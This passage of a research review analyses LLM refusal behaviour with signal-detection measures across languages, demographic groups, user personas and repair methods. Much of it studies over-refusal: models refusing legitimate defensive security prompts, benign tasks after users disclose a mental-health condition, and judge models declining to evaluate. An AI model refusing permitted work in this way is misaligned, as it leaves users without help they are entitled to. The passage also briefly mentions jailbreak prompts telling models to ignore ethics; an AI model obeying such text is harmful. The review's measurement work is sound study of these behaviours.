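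Among 200 such answers in Chinese and Hindi from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, only 40.0% were real refusals. Another 51.5% either declined because of language difficulties or were unusable. The judge found the remaining 8.5% at least partly harmful after all. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were refusals and 79.2% were language problems or unusable answers. In larger and commercial models, refusals made up 70% to 91% of such answers across all four languages.

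The line between a refusal and a failure is uncertain here too, because no human checked the categories. A generic answer with no practical detail may be a refusal rather than a failure. If such answers do not count as failures, the 51.5% falls to 34.5%.

These differences can make a model look safer as its language ability gets worse. When Nawal and colleagues translated the request instead of the page, the share of harmful answers from the four smaller models fell from 64% in English to 53% in four lower-resource languages. Counting every non-harmful answer as a hit would raise the hit rate from 36% to 47%. But the estimated share of refusals stayed near 25%, while unusable answers rose from 8% to 22%.

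When asked to summarise the harmful goal in English, these models succeeded with 99% of the English requests but only 10% to 48% of those in the lower-resource languages. By contrast, in the ten-language study that used only harmful prompts, 2.2% of Grok's replies in low-resource languages showed signs of misunderstanding.

The decision to fetch the page is easier to interpret because the software records it, so nobody has to classify an answer. Four commercial models fetched the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. For harmless requests to summarise a page, the rate was about 95% in both languages.

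If not fetching the page counts as a refusal, the hit rate is .61 in English and .27 in Igbo, while the false-alarm rate stays between .04 and .05. Discrimination falls from 1.98 in English to 1.05 in Igbo. Lowering the threshold in Igbo until the hit rate matched English would raise the false-alarm rate to about .22. This is good evidence that discrimination is worse in Igbo at this step, although the harmless requests were simple and of one kind.

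### Scoring safety and language quality separately

The evaluation in *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covers ten African languages and English, and it accounts for deflections. GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each reply handled the risk properly and, separately, whether it was coherent, complete and in the requested language. An incoherent reply to a harmful prompt earns no credit for safety. When the model did not help, another label distinguishes a proper refusal from "incidental non-assistance", where a reply does no harm only because it is too poor to be useful.

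| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The scores for safety and language quality are still not independent. Incoherent replies earn no credit for safety, so a model that writes poor Yoruba will lose points on both scales. The six models with the highest safety scores in African languages also have the six highest scores for language quality, in the same order. A low safety score could therefore reflect harmful help, needless refusals or bad grammar. The behaviour labels are more useful for diagnosis, because counting them separately for safe and unsafe prompts would give a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and two deflection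 rates.

The choice of judge also matters, because some models refuse to judge. Claude Fable 5 refused to judge 63% of the cases with unsafe prompts in English and 71% in the African languages. For safe prompts, the rates were 3% in English and 11% in the African languages. An evaluator who dropped the refused cases would lose most of those with unsafe prompts.

The rejections provide a small two-sided test. Between English and the African languages, d' falls from 2.15 to 1.79 and c falls from 0.75 to 0.34. The lower threshold accounts for most of the change, whereas in TukaBench the threshold rises. But some of the rejections may have come from a separate filter rather than the model.

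### Translated and locally written prompts

The content of a prompt can change along with its language. TukaBench has three harmful sets: the translated JailbreakBench prompts, versions adapted to African settings, and 343 prompts that writers in Nigeria composed in English for later translation. For the eight models above, average refusal rates were:

| Harmful prompts | English | Six African languages |
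|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 92% | 74% |
| Adapted to African settings | 75% | 60% |
| Written in Nigeria | 70% | 57% |

Language does not explain all of the 35-percentage-point gap between the original English prompts and the locally written ones in African languages, because 22 of those points appear in English too, when only the content changes. Part of this 22-point drop occurs because Akinode and colleagues removed prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused.

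TukaBench concludes that local content makes models more vulnerable. But it has no separate benign set for the prompts with local content, so it is unknown whether models are worse at telling harmful requests from benign ones on these prompts. Using the translated benign prompts for comparison would repeat the mistake of mixing prompt sets. It is also unclear how local those benign prompts are, because the main text says translators kept the Western names and settings, while the appendix says they replaced them.

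As with XSTest's double meanings, a loose translation could erase the small difference between getting an edge in an exam and cheating in it, and create a false alarm. A translation error can just as easily remove a false alarm. Native speakers found mistakes in the Swahili sentences given to GPT-5.2, including wrong words for some of the groups. If particular words trigger refusals, losing those words in translation could account for some of the 169 missing refusals, although Zhang, Njuguna and Feng argue that translation quality has no bearing on them.

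The effect of translation on refusal can depend on which words are translated and on the model. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated either the instruction in a harmful prompt ("write a script") or the harmful act, and left the rest in English. With Spanish, the choice changed Mistral Small 4's refusal rate by 13.7 percentage points and GPT-5.4-mini's by less than 2.

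Better translations reduce the difference between languages but do not remove it. When Nawal and colleagues kept only the Igbo requests that passed their strictest check of meaning, the rise in page fetching across ten models shrank from 27.5 to 23.3 points.

AfriGuard's prompts come closest to a matched local test. For each of about 500 scenarios per language, a model wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts about the same local situation. In one Swahili example, the safe prompt asks how to register a charity in Goma and the unsafe one asks for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency there. Three native speakers labelled each prompt, and reviewers corrected the translations. However, all the prompts began as English text and may not resemble what a Swahili speaker would type.

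## Groups of people: those a request mentions and those who make it

A request can mention a group of people, such as Mexicans or Muslims, and it can also reveal something about the person who wrote it. Either may affect whether a model refuses. Researchers test the first by changing only the group mentioned, and the second by keeping the request the same and changing the information the model has about the user. Most studies of both kinds use only harmful requests or only benign ones, so they measure H or FA but not both.

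### Requests about different groups

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, measured only H. They took 800 harmful requests that could target anyone, such as one for an essay on why a group should not hold important jobs in tech firms. They inserted each of 41 groups, defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality, into every request and sent the prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

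Among religious groups, every model refused requests targeting Jews or Muslims most often and those targeting Taoists least often. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the most refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among those with the fewest. Requests about transgender people were refused more often than requests about men or women, except by GPT-4o, for which gender made no significant difference. The models therefore protect some groups from harmful requests better than others. They may recognise the harm better when the target is Jewish, or they may be more willing to refuse anything that mentions Jews.

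Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, measured only false alarms (FA). They gave nine models about 47,000 English texts, most of them hateful or abusive, and asked the models to remove the toxicity while keeping the original meaning. They treated this task as benign, so every refusal was a false alarm. They also counted replies that rewrote the text but added moral advice. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the dataset.

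To compare groups, Im and colleagues divided each category's share of the false refusals by its share of the texts. Rearranging the terms shows that this ratio is the category's false-alarm rate divided by the overall one:

(refused in category / all refused) / (texts in category / all texts) = FA(category) / FA(overall).

The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender. If the overall false-alarm rate were 10%, the model would refuse 16.3% of the texts about nationality and 8.1% of those about gender. If discrimination were equal for both, this gap would mean that the refusal threshold was 0.42 lower for nationality. But the gap could also arise if discrimination were poorer on the texts about nationality, or if those texts were more toxic. The models generally refused the more toxic texts, and the ratio does not adjust for toxicity.

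The same limit applies to a remedy in the paper. False refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1% when the English texts were translated into Chinese, rewritten in Chinese and translated back. Because the test included no harmful requests, the result doesn't show whether the remedy improved discrimination or only raised the refusal threshold.

### The audit's correction for toxic prompts

Al Hasan and Biswas had both toxic and benign statements about 13 groups in their audit of 21 models. They point out that a group's overall refusal rate will be higher if more of the statements about it are toxic, even if the model treats all groups alike. Their correction gives every group the same mix:

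adjusted refusal rate = P(toxic) × H(group) + P(benign) × FA(group),

where P(toxic) and P(benign) are the shares in the whole benchmark. Suppose that a model refuses 90% of toxic statements and 10% of benign ones about some group. If 60% of the statements about that group are toxic, its raw refusal rate is 58%. With the benchmark's even mix it would be 50%, so the correction removes 8 percentage points. In general,

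raw rate − adjusted rate = (toxic share for the group − toxic share overall) × (H − FA).

For a model that refuses toxic statements more often than benign ones, a positive gap therefore means the group had more than its share of toxic statements. In their table, Al Hasan and Biswas label positive gaps as over-protection, which does not follow from the formula. The gaps are small. For Llama-3-8B, they range from −0.96 points for women to 1.16 for people with physical disabilities.

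The adjusted rate still mixes H and FA. English and language C in the first section's example would both have an adjusted rate of 50%, although discrimination is much worse in C. Reporting H and FA separately for each group makes the correction unnecessary, because each rate covers only toxic or only benign statements.

Al Hasan and Biswas report both error rates by group for only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and only for its two most-refused groups. As elsewhere in their audit, the rate for toxic statements includes every harmless reply, not only refusals.

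| Statements about | Harmless replies to toxic statements | Benign refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 groups | 99.89% | 8.61% | 4.43 | −0.85 |
| Latino people | 99.84% | 11.52% | 4.15 | −0.87 |
| Jewish people | 99.81% | 16.32% | 3.88 | −0.96 |

The model refused benign statements about Jewish people almost twice as often as benign statements in general. If a lower refusal threshold were the only cause, unsafe answers about Jewish people should have fallen from 0.11% to about 0.03%, but the rate was 0.19%. This suggests that the model is worse at telling harmful statements from benign ones when they are about Jewish people. The evidence is weak, because 0.19% is only about 19 replies, and the audit's second judge found ten times as many unsafe answers from this model across all groups.

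Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Their results by group clearly support this only for Airavata, which gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of toxic statements about mental disability and 2.6% to 5.7% of those about other groups. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave fewer unsafe answers about mental disability than about any other group.

### Personas, dialects and stated identities

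In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 15 personas on 16 open-weight models. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive it is. These tasks are harmless, so the study measures FA. With personas, the models refused an average of 1.4% of the logic questions, 5.6% of the politeness questions and 14.7% of the offensiveness questions. They refused most often with a Black persona (14.7%) and a White one (12.3%), and least often with a man (4.3%) and an able-bodied person (4.2%). The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona.

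However, these personas are not users. The prompts are questions about how "a Black person" would classify a text, so a model may refuse because answering would mean speaking for a whole race. That would also explain why the White persona ranks second. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) has the same limitation. Llama-3.1-8B refused to play 8% to 10% of 627 simulated respondents to a survey about abortion, including 8% of the White respondents and 75% of those whose race was "Other".

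Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, did vary the user. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to continue 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia, again a benign task. In three versions the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the others the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singlish or standard English.

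Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, but only 38 of these replies were explicit refusals. The rest were deflections, such as a request for the full prompt. The user who claimed to be Black received 630 deflections, and the White and Singaporean users received 848 between them. When there was no biography, Gemma deflected 95 times in standard English, 116 times in African American Vernacular English and 16 times in Singlish.

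Haq and Saldías describe the low numbers for dialects as a "dialect jailbreak" that gets past safety filters. But African American Vernacular English had slightly more deflections than standard English, which does not support that description. Most of the difference came from adding a biography, whatever race it gave, though claiming to be Black had a further effect. A model that asks for the rest of a sentence may be confused rather than refusing, so the result is weak evidence about a refusal threshold.

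### Defenders who say they are authorized

Security workers need to discuss the same attacks as the people they defend against. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts had a legitimate purpose, so the refusal rate again measures FA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%, and the overall rate was 12.2%. The models refused most often when asked to secure a system's configuration (43.8%) or analyse malware (34.3%), and never refused log analysis.

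Prompts containing words such as "exploit" and "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for prompts without them. Prompts with a sign of authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team", were also refused more often than other prompts (21.8% against 11.6%). This could be because students mention their authorization when they ask for something risky. To check, Campbell and colleagues had a model rewrite refused prompts without the authorization, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

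That drop probably overstates the effect. If they retried only prompts a model had refused, the refusal rate could fall but not rise, and some replies would have changed by chance even without the rewriting. Resending the same prompts unchanged would show how many replies change by chance. The sample is also small, since the published rates imply that only about 6% of the prompts, or roughly 140, mentioned authorization. The refusal rates are probably too high as well. In a check of 200 replies, the automatic rule classed 50% as refusals, while human annotators classed 35% as refusals.

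### A user's biography on harmful and benign tasks

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) varied what users said about themselves on both harmful and benign tasks, so d' and c can be calculated. It tested eight models on 176 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a test for AI agents that use tools over several steps, and on their benign counterparts. In one condition, the user gave no biography. In the second, the user claimed to be a project coordinator who enjoys reading, films and occasional travel. The third added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to that biography. A judge model recorded a refusal if the agent declined at any point in the task.

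Four models refused enough benign tasks to make the calculation useful. The arrows go from no biography to the plain biography, and then to the biography with the mental health sentence.

| Model | Harmful refused | Benign refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.3% → 94.9% → 95.5% | 27.8% → 38.1% → 46.0% | 2.17 → 1.94 → 1.80 | −0.50 → −0.67 → −0.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.6% → 90.3% → 92.0% | 19.3% → 27.8% → 32.4% | 2.07 → 1.89 → 1.86 | −0.17 → −0.36 → −0.47 |
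| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.9% → 87.5% → 89.2% | 11.4% → 13.1% → 15.9% | 2.33 → 2.27 → 2.24 | 0.04 → −0.01 → −0.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9% → 52.8% → 59.1% | 11.4% → 15.3% → 15.9% | 1.18 → 1.09 → 1.23 | 0.62 → 0.48 → 0.38 |

The threshold fell in all four models, and on a common scale it moved further than discrimination did. The threshold shift explains most of the change in refusals for Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5.2. The result for Opus is less clear, because its d' fell by 0.37, which moves each z-score by 0.19, while the change in c moves each by 0.30. If only the threshold had moved, Opus would have refused about 173 of the 176 harmful tasks while refusing 46% of the benign ones. It refused 168, so the apparent loss of discrimination depends on about five tasks.

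The other four models (DeepSeek 3.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro) refused at most four benign tasks in any condition. (Yildirim's text gives GPT-5 mini a benign refusal rate of 11.4% without a biography, but the paper's comparison of harmful and benign tasks implies 1.1%.) DeepSeek refused 84 harmful tasks and one benign task without a biography, and 109 harmful tasks and no benign ones with the full disclosure. This may not show better discrimination, because a lower refusal threshold alone would have led to only about three benign refusals, and the difference between three and zero could be chance.

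In Opus, Haiku and GPT-5.2, the job and hobbies in the biography, rather than the mental health sentence, alone account for more than half of the fall in c. Adding the mental health sentence did not significantly change any model's refusals of harmful or benign tasks after Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons. In a smaller test, disclosing a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently reproduce the effect of the mental health disclosure. That effect may therefore be partly specific to mental health, but the main experiment is too small to establish this.

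Yildirim also ran the harmful tasks with a jailbreak, a passage telling the model to ignore ethics and never refuse. DeepSeek then refused none of them, with or without a biography. These results can't be combined with the benign refusal rates to calculate d', because the benign tasks did not include the jailbreak.

### Equal error rates for every group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed a standard of equal treatment called equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A decision meets this standard if it is independent of group membership among cases with the same true outcome. For refusals, this means H and FA must each be the same in every group.

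Hardt and colleagues contrast equalized odds with demographic parity, which requires the same overall rate of decisions in every group. Under demographic parity, even a perfect detector could not refuse one group more often when that group made more harmful requests. A model could also refuse one group's harmful requests and another group's benign ones, as long as the overall refusal rates matched. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which requires equal treatment only of people who deserve the favourable outcome. Here those people are the ones making benign requests, so only the false-alarm rate (FA) would have to be equal across groups.

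When a model discriminates equally well for two groups, separate thresholds can achieve equalized odds. Suppose d' is 2 for both groups, but c is 0 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 2. The model refuses 84% of harmful and 16% of benign requests for group 1, and 69% of harmful and 7% of benign requests for group 2. Lowering group 2's threshold by 0.5 raises its refusal rates to match group 1's.

Now suppose that d' is only 1 for group 2:

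| Choice | Group 1: harmful, benign refused | Group 2: harmful, benign refused |
|---|---|---|
| Equalize FA only | 84%, 16% | 50%, 16% |
| Equalize H only | 84%, 16% | 84%, 50% |
| Improve detection for group 2 | 84%, 16% | 84%, 16% |
| Make decisions worse for group 1 | 69%, 31% | 69%, 31% |

No threshold for group 2 reaches 84% and 16%. Equal rates therefore require better detection for group 2 or worse decisions for group 1. A threshold alone can't produce the rates in the last row either, because with equal spread the two groups' ROC curves meet only where the model refuses everything or nothing. To get those rates, the developer would have to decide about 44% of group 1's requests by coin toss, ignoring the evidence.

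Making decisions worse for one group is hard to defend, particularly when the extra misses may harm third parties. Hardt and colleagues still see an advantage in the rule, because it moves the burden of poor classification from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to improve the detector. This works only if the developer chooses to improve detection instead of accepting more errors.

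A developer could raise Opus 4.5's refusal threshold for the user with a mental health condition until benign refusals fell back to 27.8%. At a d' of 1.80, the model would then refuse 89% of harmful tasks, compared with 94% for a user with no biography. The system would also have to identify which users have a mental health condition, whereas the group that a request mentions is usually in the text.

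### When people disagree about the labels

All these calculations treat the labels "harmful" and "benign" as correct. Equalized odds also does, and Hardt and colleagues call it "oblivious" because it uses only the joint statistics of group, decision and recorded outcome. If the labels for one group are more contested, the model can seem worse at telling harmful requests from benign ones for that group without making more mistakes by its own standard.

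A hypothetical model refuses exactly the requests that one panel considers harmful, but a second panel labels the test requests. For requests about group 1, the first panel disagrees with 5% of the second panel's "harmful" labels and 5% of its "benign" ones. The model therefore refuses 95% of the requests labelled harmful and 5% of those labelled benign, which gives a d' of 3.29. For group 2, the first panel disagrees with 15% of each, so the refusal rates are 85% and 15% and d' is 2.07. The difference in d' is due entirely to the panels disagreeing more about group 2.

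When the two panels disagree mostly in one direction, the disagreement looks like a different refusal threshold. If the second panel is stricter, so that the first disagrees with 15% of the second's "harmful" labels but only 1% of its "benign" ones, d' is 3.36 and c is 0.65. The model then appears too permissive, although it is only following the first panel's more lenient standard.

Several labels in these studies are open to dispute. Im and colleagues asked for rewrites that keep the original meaning. A polite version of a hateful claim may still be hateful, so some people would defend refusing to write one. Refusing to guess what a Black person would find offensive is also easy to defend. Khorramrouz and Levy's method depends on a harmful request being equally harmful whatever group it targets, but Al Hasan and Biswas note that the same phrase can do more harm to some groups because of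 their history.

A label based on whether the public approves of a refusal could measure the refusal's tone more than the harm in the request. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a chatbot replied explained 22% of the variation in people's ethical judgments, and the user's intent explained 0.04%.

Evaluators can also keep only clear cases. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), a test of cybersecurity requests, three experts reviewed 300 candidates and kept the 150 that all of them accepted as realistic and suitable for their category. This makes the labels more reliable, but it can make the test easier by removing the ambiguous requests that cause defenders trouble. They could instead keep each person's labels and calculate d' and c under each set. If a gap between groups appears under every set, disagreement about the labels probably didn't cause it.

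### A stated role as evidence

A fair model may need to consider who is asking, because the user's identity can change whether an answer is safe. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a class of replies that are safe for the general population but risky for a particular group of users. A model can recognise these replies only if it uses what it knows about the user. A stated purpose can also change the right label. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a set of biology prompts, a request belongs in the "should refuse" category only if it mentions no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose.

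The difficulty is that anyone can type "I'm on the blue team". How much the claim is worth depends on who makes it:

odds of harm after the claim = odds before × (share of harmful requests with the claim / share of benign requests with the claim).

Suppose that 10% of security requests are harmful and that 6% of benign ones claim authorization, about the share in the student competition. If 2% of harmful requests also claim it, the claim lowers the chance that a request is harmful from 10% to 3.6%, and the model should be more willing to help. If 30% do, the claim raises that chance to 36%, and more caution is justified. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. Whether that is a mistake depends on how often attackers make the claim, which a dataset of defenders' requests can't show.

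A proper test would add the same claim to matched harmful and benign requests. RefusalBench can't provide this test because none of its "should refuse" prompts contains a false claim of a good purpose, so a model that accepted every such claim would score no worse on them. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) covers only harmful requests. Across eight models, stating the requester's personal motivation raised refusals from 55% to 63%. That increase could reflect better recognition of bad intent or a generally lower refusal threshold for requests with personal details, as occurred with a harmless biography in Yildirim's experiment.

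In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) argues that authorization should reach the model as a signal from the system, not as text in the prompt. If a provider verified a user's job, the claim would be harder for attackers to fake and therefore stronger evidence of a benign purpose. The provider could then set a higher refusal threshold for verified defenders. If their threshold rose as it did for language B in the first section's example, their false alarm rate would fall from 10% to 3%, but the hit rate on any harmful requests they made would also fall, from 90% to 75%.

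This would break equalized odds between verified and unverified users, because an honest amateur would be refused three times as often as an honest professional. Supporters can reply that Hardt and colleagues designed the standard for attributes such as race, religion and disability, and that a security job bears directly on whether a request about malware is legitimate. Even so, students, volunteers and people in small organisations may have an equally good purpose but no credential to prove it.

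## Repairs that move the threshold and repairs that improve discrimination

The best place to set a model's refusal threshold depends on how common harmful requests are, how bad each kind of error is, and how well the model discriminates between harmful and harmless requests.

### Where the threshold should be

Suppose that a share p of all requests is harmful, so the odds that a new request is harmful are p/(1 − p). The evidence in the request multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often evidence of that strength comes from harmful requests than from benign ones. Answering does damage only if the request is harmful, and refusing does damage only if it is benign. On average, refusing is the cheaper choice when the likelihood ratio exceeds

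β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false refusal / cost of harmful compliance).

In the normal model, with the evidence x counted from the midpoint between the two distributions, dividing one bell curve by the other gives a likelihood ratio of e^(d'x). This equals β at x = ln(β)/d', so the best threshold is

c = ln(β)/d'.

If 1% of requests are harmful and complying with one is 50 times as bad as a false refusal, β is 99/50 = 1.98. The best c is then 0.27 at a d' of 2.56 (English in the first section's example) and 0.50 at a d' of 1.36 (language C). The table gives the weighted total of errors per 10,000 requests, counting each false refusal as 1 and each instance of harmful compliance as 50.

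| d' | c | Harmful refused | Benign refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.56 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 1,490 |
| 2.56 | 0.27 (best) | 84% | 6% | 1,380 |
| 1.36 | 0 | 75% | 25% | 3,700 |
| 1.36 | 0.50 (best) | 57% | 12% | 3,320 |

Equal thresholds are therefore not always right. Under these assumptions, a model should refuse less readily in the language where it discriminates worse, because more of its refusals there would be mistakes. It should refuse more readily there once harmful compliance is more than 99 times as bad as a false refusal, which makes β less than 1. If harmful compliance is 1,000 times as bad, the best c is −0.90 for the better detector and −1.70 for the worse one, which would then refuse 85% of benign requests. Thresholds chosen this way can also conflict with equalized odds.

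Resetting the threshold in language C cuts the loss from errors by about 10%. Raising its d' to the English level and using the best threshold for that d' would cut the loss by 63%.

Evaluators who combine the two error rates into one score also choose how bad each error is relative to the other, often without saying so. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) weight the rate of successful attacks by λ and the rate of over-refusal by 1 − λ. They recommend a λ of 0.5 for general assistants and 0.7 to 0.9 for areas such as healthcare. Minimising this score sets β to (1 − λ)/λ. If 1% of requests are harmful, a λ of 0.5 implies that harmful compliance is 99 times as bad as a false refusal, and a λ of 0.9 implies 891 times. The cost ratio of 50 corresponds to a λ of 0.34, which is in the range they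 suggest for coding and creative tools.

### A threshold that the developer can set

Developers usually can't adjust a language model's refusal threshold directly, though system prompts and temperature shift it indirectly. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained an adjustable threshold into Llama-3 8B. In their training examples, every refusal began with a special refusal marker and every answer with a response marker, so the trained model starts each reply by giving the refusal marker a probability. The developer chooses a cut-off, T, and the software inserts the marker whenever its probability exceeds T. The model then usually continues with a refusal. Lowering T produces more refusals without retraining.

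Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,000 queries that the model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Most of the first group are harmless queries that are incomplete, have no definite answer, treat the model as a person, or need abilities that it lacks. Setting T to 0.1, instead of letting the model choose its marker by ordinary sampling, raised the refusal rate on the 379 answerable queries from 13.3% to 22.8%. The table compares each category with those 379 queries.

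| Should be refused because the query | Refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| treats the model as a person | 87.8% → 93.8% | 2.28 → 2.28 | −0.03 → −0.40 |
| is incomplete | 90.7% → 95.0% | 2.44 → 2.39 | −0.11 → −0.45 |
| has no definite answer | 85.8% → 88.5% | 2.18 → 1.95 | 0.02 → −0.23 |
| needs abilities the model lacks | 90.4% → 94.8% | 2.42 → 2.37 | −0.10 → −0.44 |

The threshold fell in every category while d' stayed the same or dropped slightly. Refusals of unsafe queries rose from 99.5% to 100%, too close to the ceiling for a useful d'.

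Installing this control required training, which did change discrimination. For queries beyond the model's abilities, d' was 1.55 after training on refusals alone, 2.07 when the training data also included similar queries with proper answers, and 2.42 with the markers as well.

The control also has limits. About 5% of replies did not match their marker, for example when the model began with the refusal marker and then answered. In a separate test on questions about recent events, no setting brought the false-alarm rate below about 35%, because the model refused some queries even after the response marker.

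Some harms are worse than others, so a developer may want several thresholds. Jain and colleagues trained another version with a separate refusal marker for each category and lowered the cut-off for two of them. Refusals rose from about 85% to 90% in one category and 94% in the other, while the model refused only one more of the 379 answerable queries. But they chose the cut-offs using the same test queries, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

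### A threshold on only part of the system

In a system with more than one detector, raising one threshold can make discrimination look worse. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and checks its first reply. It scores the prompt for harm, with fixed rules for obvious cases and a classifier on the model's activations for the rest. If the model answered and the score is above a refusal threshold, RISA replaces the answer with a standard refusal. If the model refused and the score is below a second, lower threshold, RISA has the model try again with guidance on answering safely. Otherwise it keeps the first reply.

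Chang and colleagues raised the refusal threshold from 0.70 to 0.95 and kept the lower threshold fixed. The rates below combine their 500 harmful and 300 benign prompts.

| Model | Harmful refused | Benign refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% → 80% | 22% → 21% | 1.93 → 1.64 | −0.20 → −0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96% → 86% | 10% → 7% | 3.03 → 2.56 | −0.23 → 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% → 89% | 41% → 40% | 1.80 → 1.47 | −0.67 → −0.47 |

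d' fell by 0.3 to 0.5 even though neither the model nor the classifier changed. The refusal threshold controls only the refusals that the system adds to the model's own. In the two Qwen models, most refusals of benign requests came from the model itself, so raising the threshold removed many hits and very few false alarms. The system as a whole does not move along the curve that the equal-spread formula assumes.

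The full system, with thresholds calibrated for each model, discriminated much better than the models alone. On all 800 prompts, d' rose from 1.28 to 2.03 for Qwen2.5, from 2.08 to 3.03 for Llama and from 0.76 to 1.89 for Qwen3. A threshold shift cannot explain these gains. They come from the classifier, which adds a new detector with an AUC of .98 to .99.

These gains are smaller on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts closely resemble each other. There, d' rose by only 0.46, 0.20 and 0.35, while c fell by 0.37, 0.77 and 0.53. On a common scale, the threshold moved further than discrimination in all three models. With 100 prompts of each kind, the gains in d' are uncertain. Part of the classifier's success on the full set may come from differences between the collections that supplied the harmful and benign prompts.

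More refusals also did not always mean less harm. On Do-Not-Answer, one of the harmful sets, Qwen3 refused 55% of prompts on its own and 92% with the full system. It gave almost no unsafe answers in either case, so the extra refusals mostly replaced harmless replies.

### Moving a model's readiness to act

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* provides the clearest evidence that a repair can move the threshold while leaving discrimination largely unchanged. It studies the decision to act, so its signs are the reverse of those for refusal, and a high criterion means reluctance to act.

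*Sensitivity or Criterion?* introduces a test called FlipAct, which asks 44 open models whether using some tool is wise in a given situation. A humidifier helps in a very dry room and does harm in a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scores each question from −3 to 3 according to how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal, and the right answer is "yes" whenever the score is above zero. The researchers then fit a curve to each model's answers:

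P(yes) = σ(a × (score − τ)).

The slope a measures sensitivity and corresponds to d'. The criterion τ is the score at which the model outputs "yes" half the time, and corresponds to c.

Among models that answered without reasoning first, 21 had a well-determined criterion, and 18 of these were biased against acting. Size did not determine the criterion, since two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of 2.18 and −1.10. Some of the bias against acting was only a tendency to answer "no". When the researchers reworded the questions so that "no" meant act, they found that this tendency accounted for most of the criterion in 4 of the 16 models they tested.

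The FlipAct criterion has a fixed zero, but the zero of c depends on each benchmark's prompts, so one can't compare criteria from different benchmarks. For the same reason, a developer can't compute the best c for ordinary traffic and apply it to a benchmark of tricky prompts. Across 18 models, the FlipAct criterion had a correlation of −.01 with c on When2Call, another test of when to use a tool. FlipAct sensitivity did predict d' on three of the four outside benchmarks.

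One of the two ways the researchers moved the criterion was steering. They found a direction in a model's activations that predicted its own "yes" and "no" answers, then added some of that direction to the activations as the model ran. On When2Call, all five models they steered became more likely to act. Mistral Small's c fell from 0.39 to −0.13, and it called the tool in 55% of cases instead of 37%. The researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value, which partly explains why d' stayed stable. The effect was also less general than these five models suggest. Of 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only four of those moved more than they did with either control direction.

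In distillation, each of four models was trained to reproduce the answers of its own steered copy, which put the shift into the weights. For comparison, the same models were trained on the correct answers. Each cell below gives the values before training, after distillation and after training on correct answers.

| Model | Sensitivity, a | Criterion, τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, 0.55, 1.09 | 2.33, −2.11, −0.02 | 60%, 64%, 78% |
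| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, 0.73, 1.22 | 1.88, 0.86, 0.18 | 65%, 70%, 83% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36, 0.35, 1.56 | 2.17, 0.30, −0.41 | 59%, 61%, 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59, 0.42, 1.16 | 3.47, 0.19, 0.08 | 59%, 62%, 79% |

Distillation shifted the criterion substantially, but no model had a statistically significant change in sensitivity. This does not show that sensitivity stayed the same. A further test ruled out changes larger than 0.12 in Qwen3.5 and Gemma but was inconclusive for the other two models.

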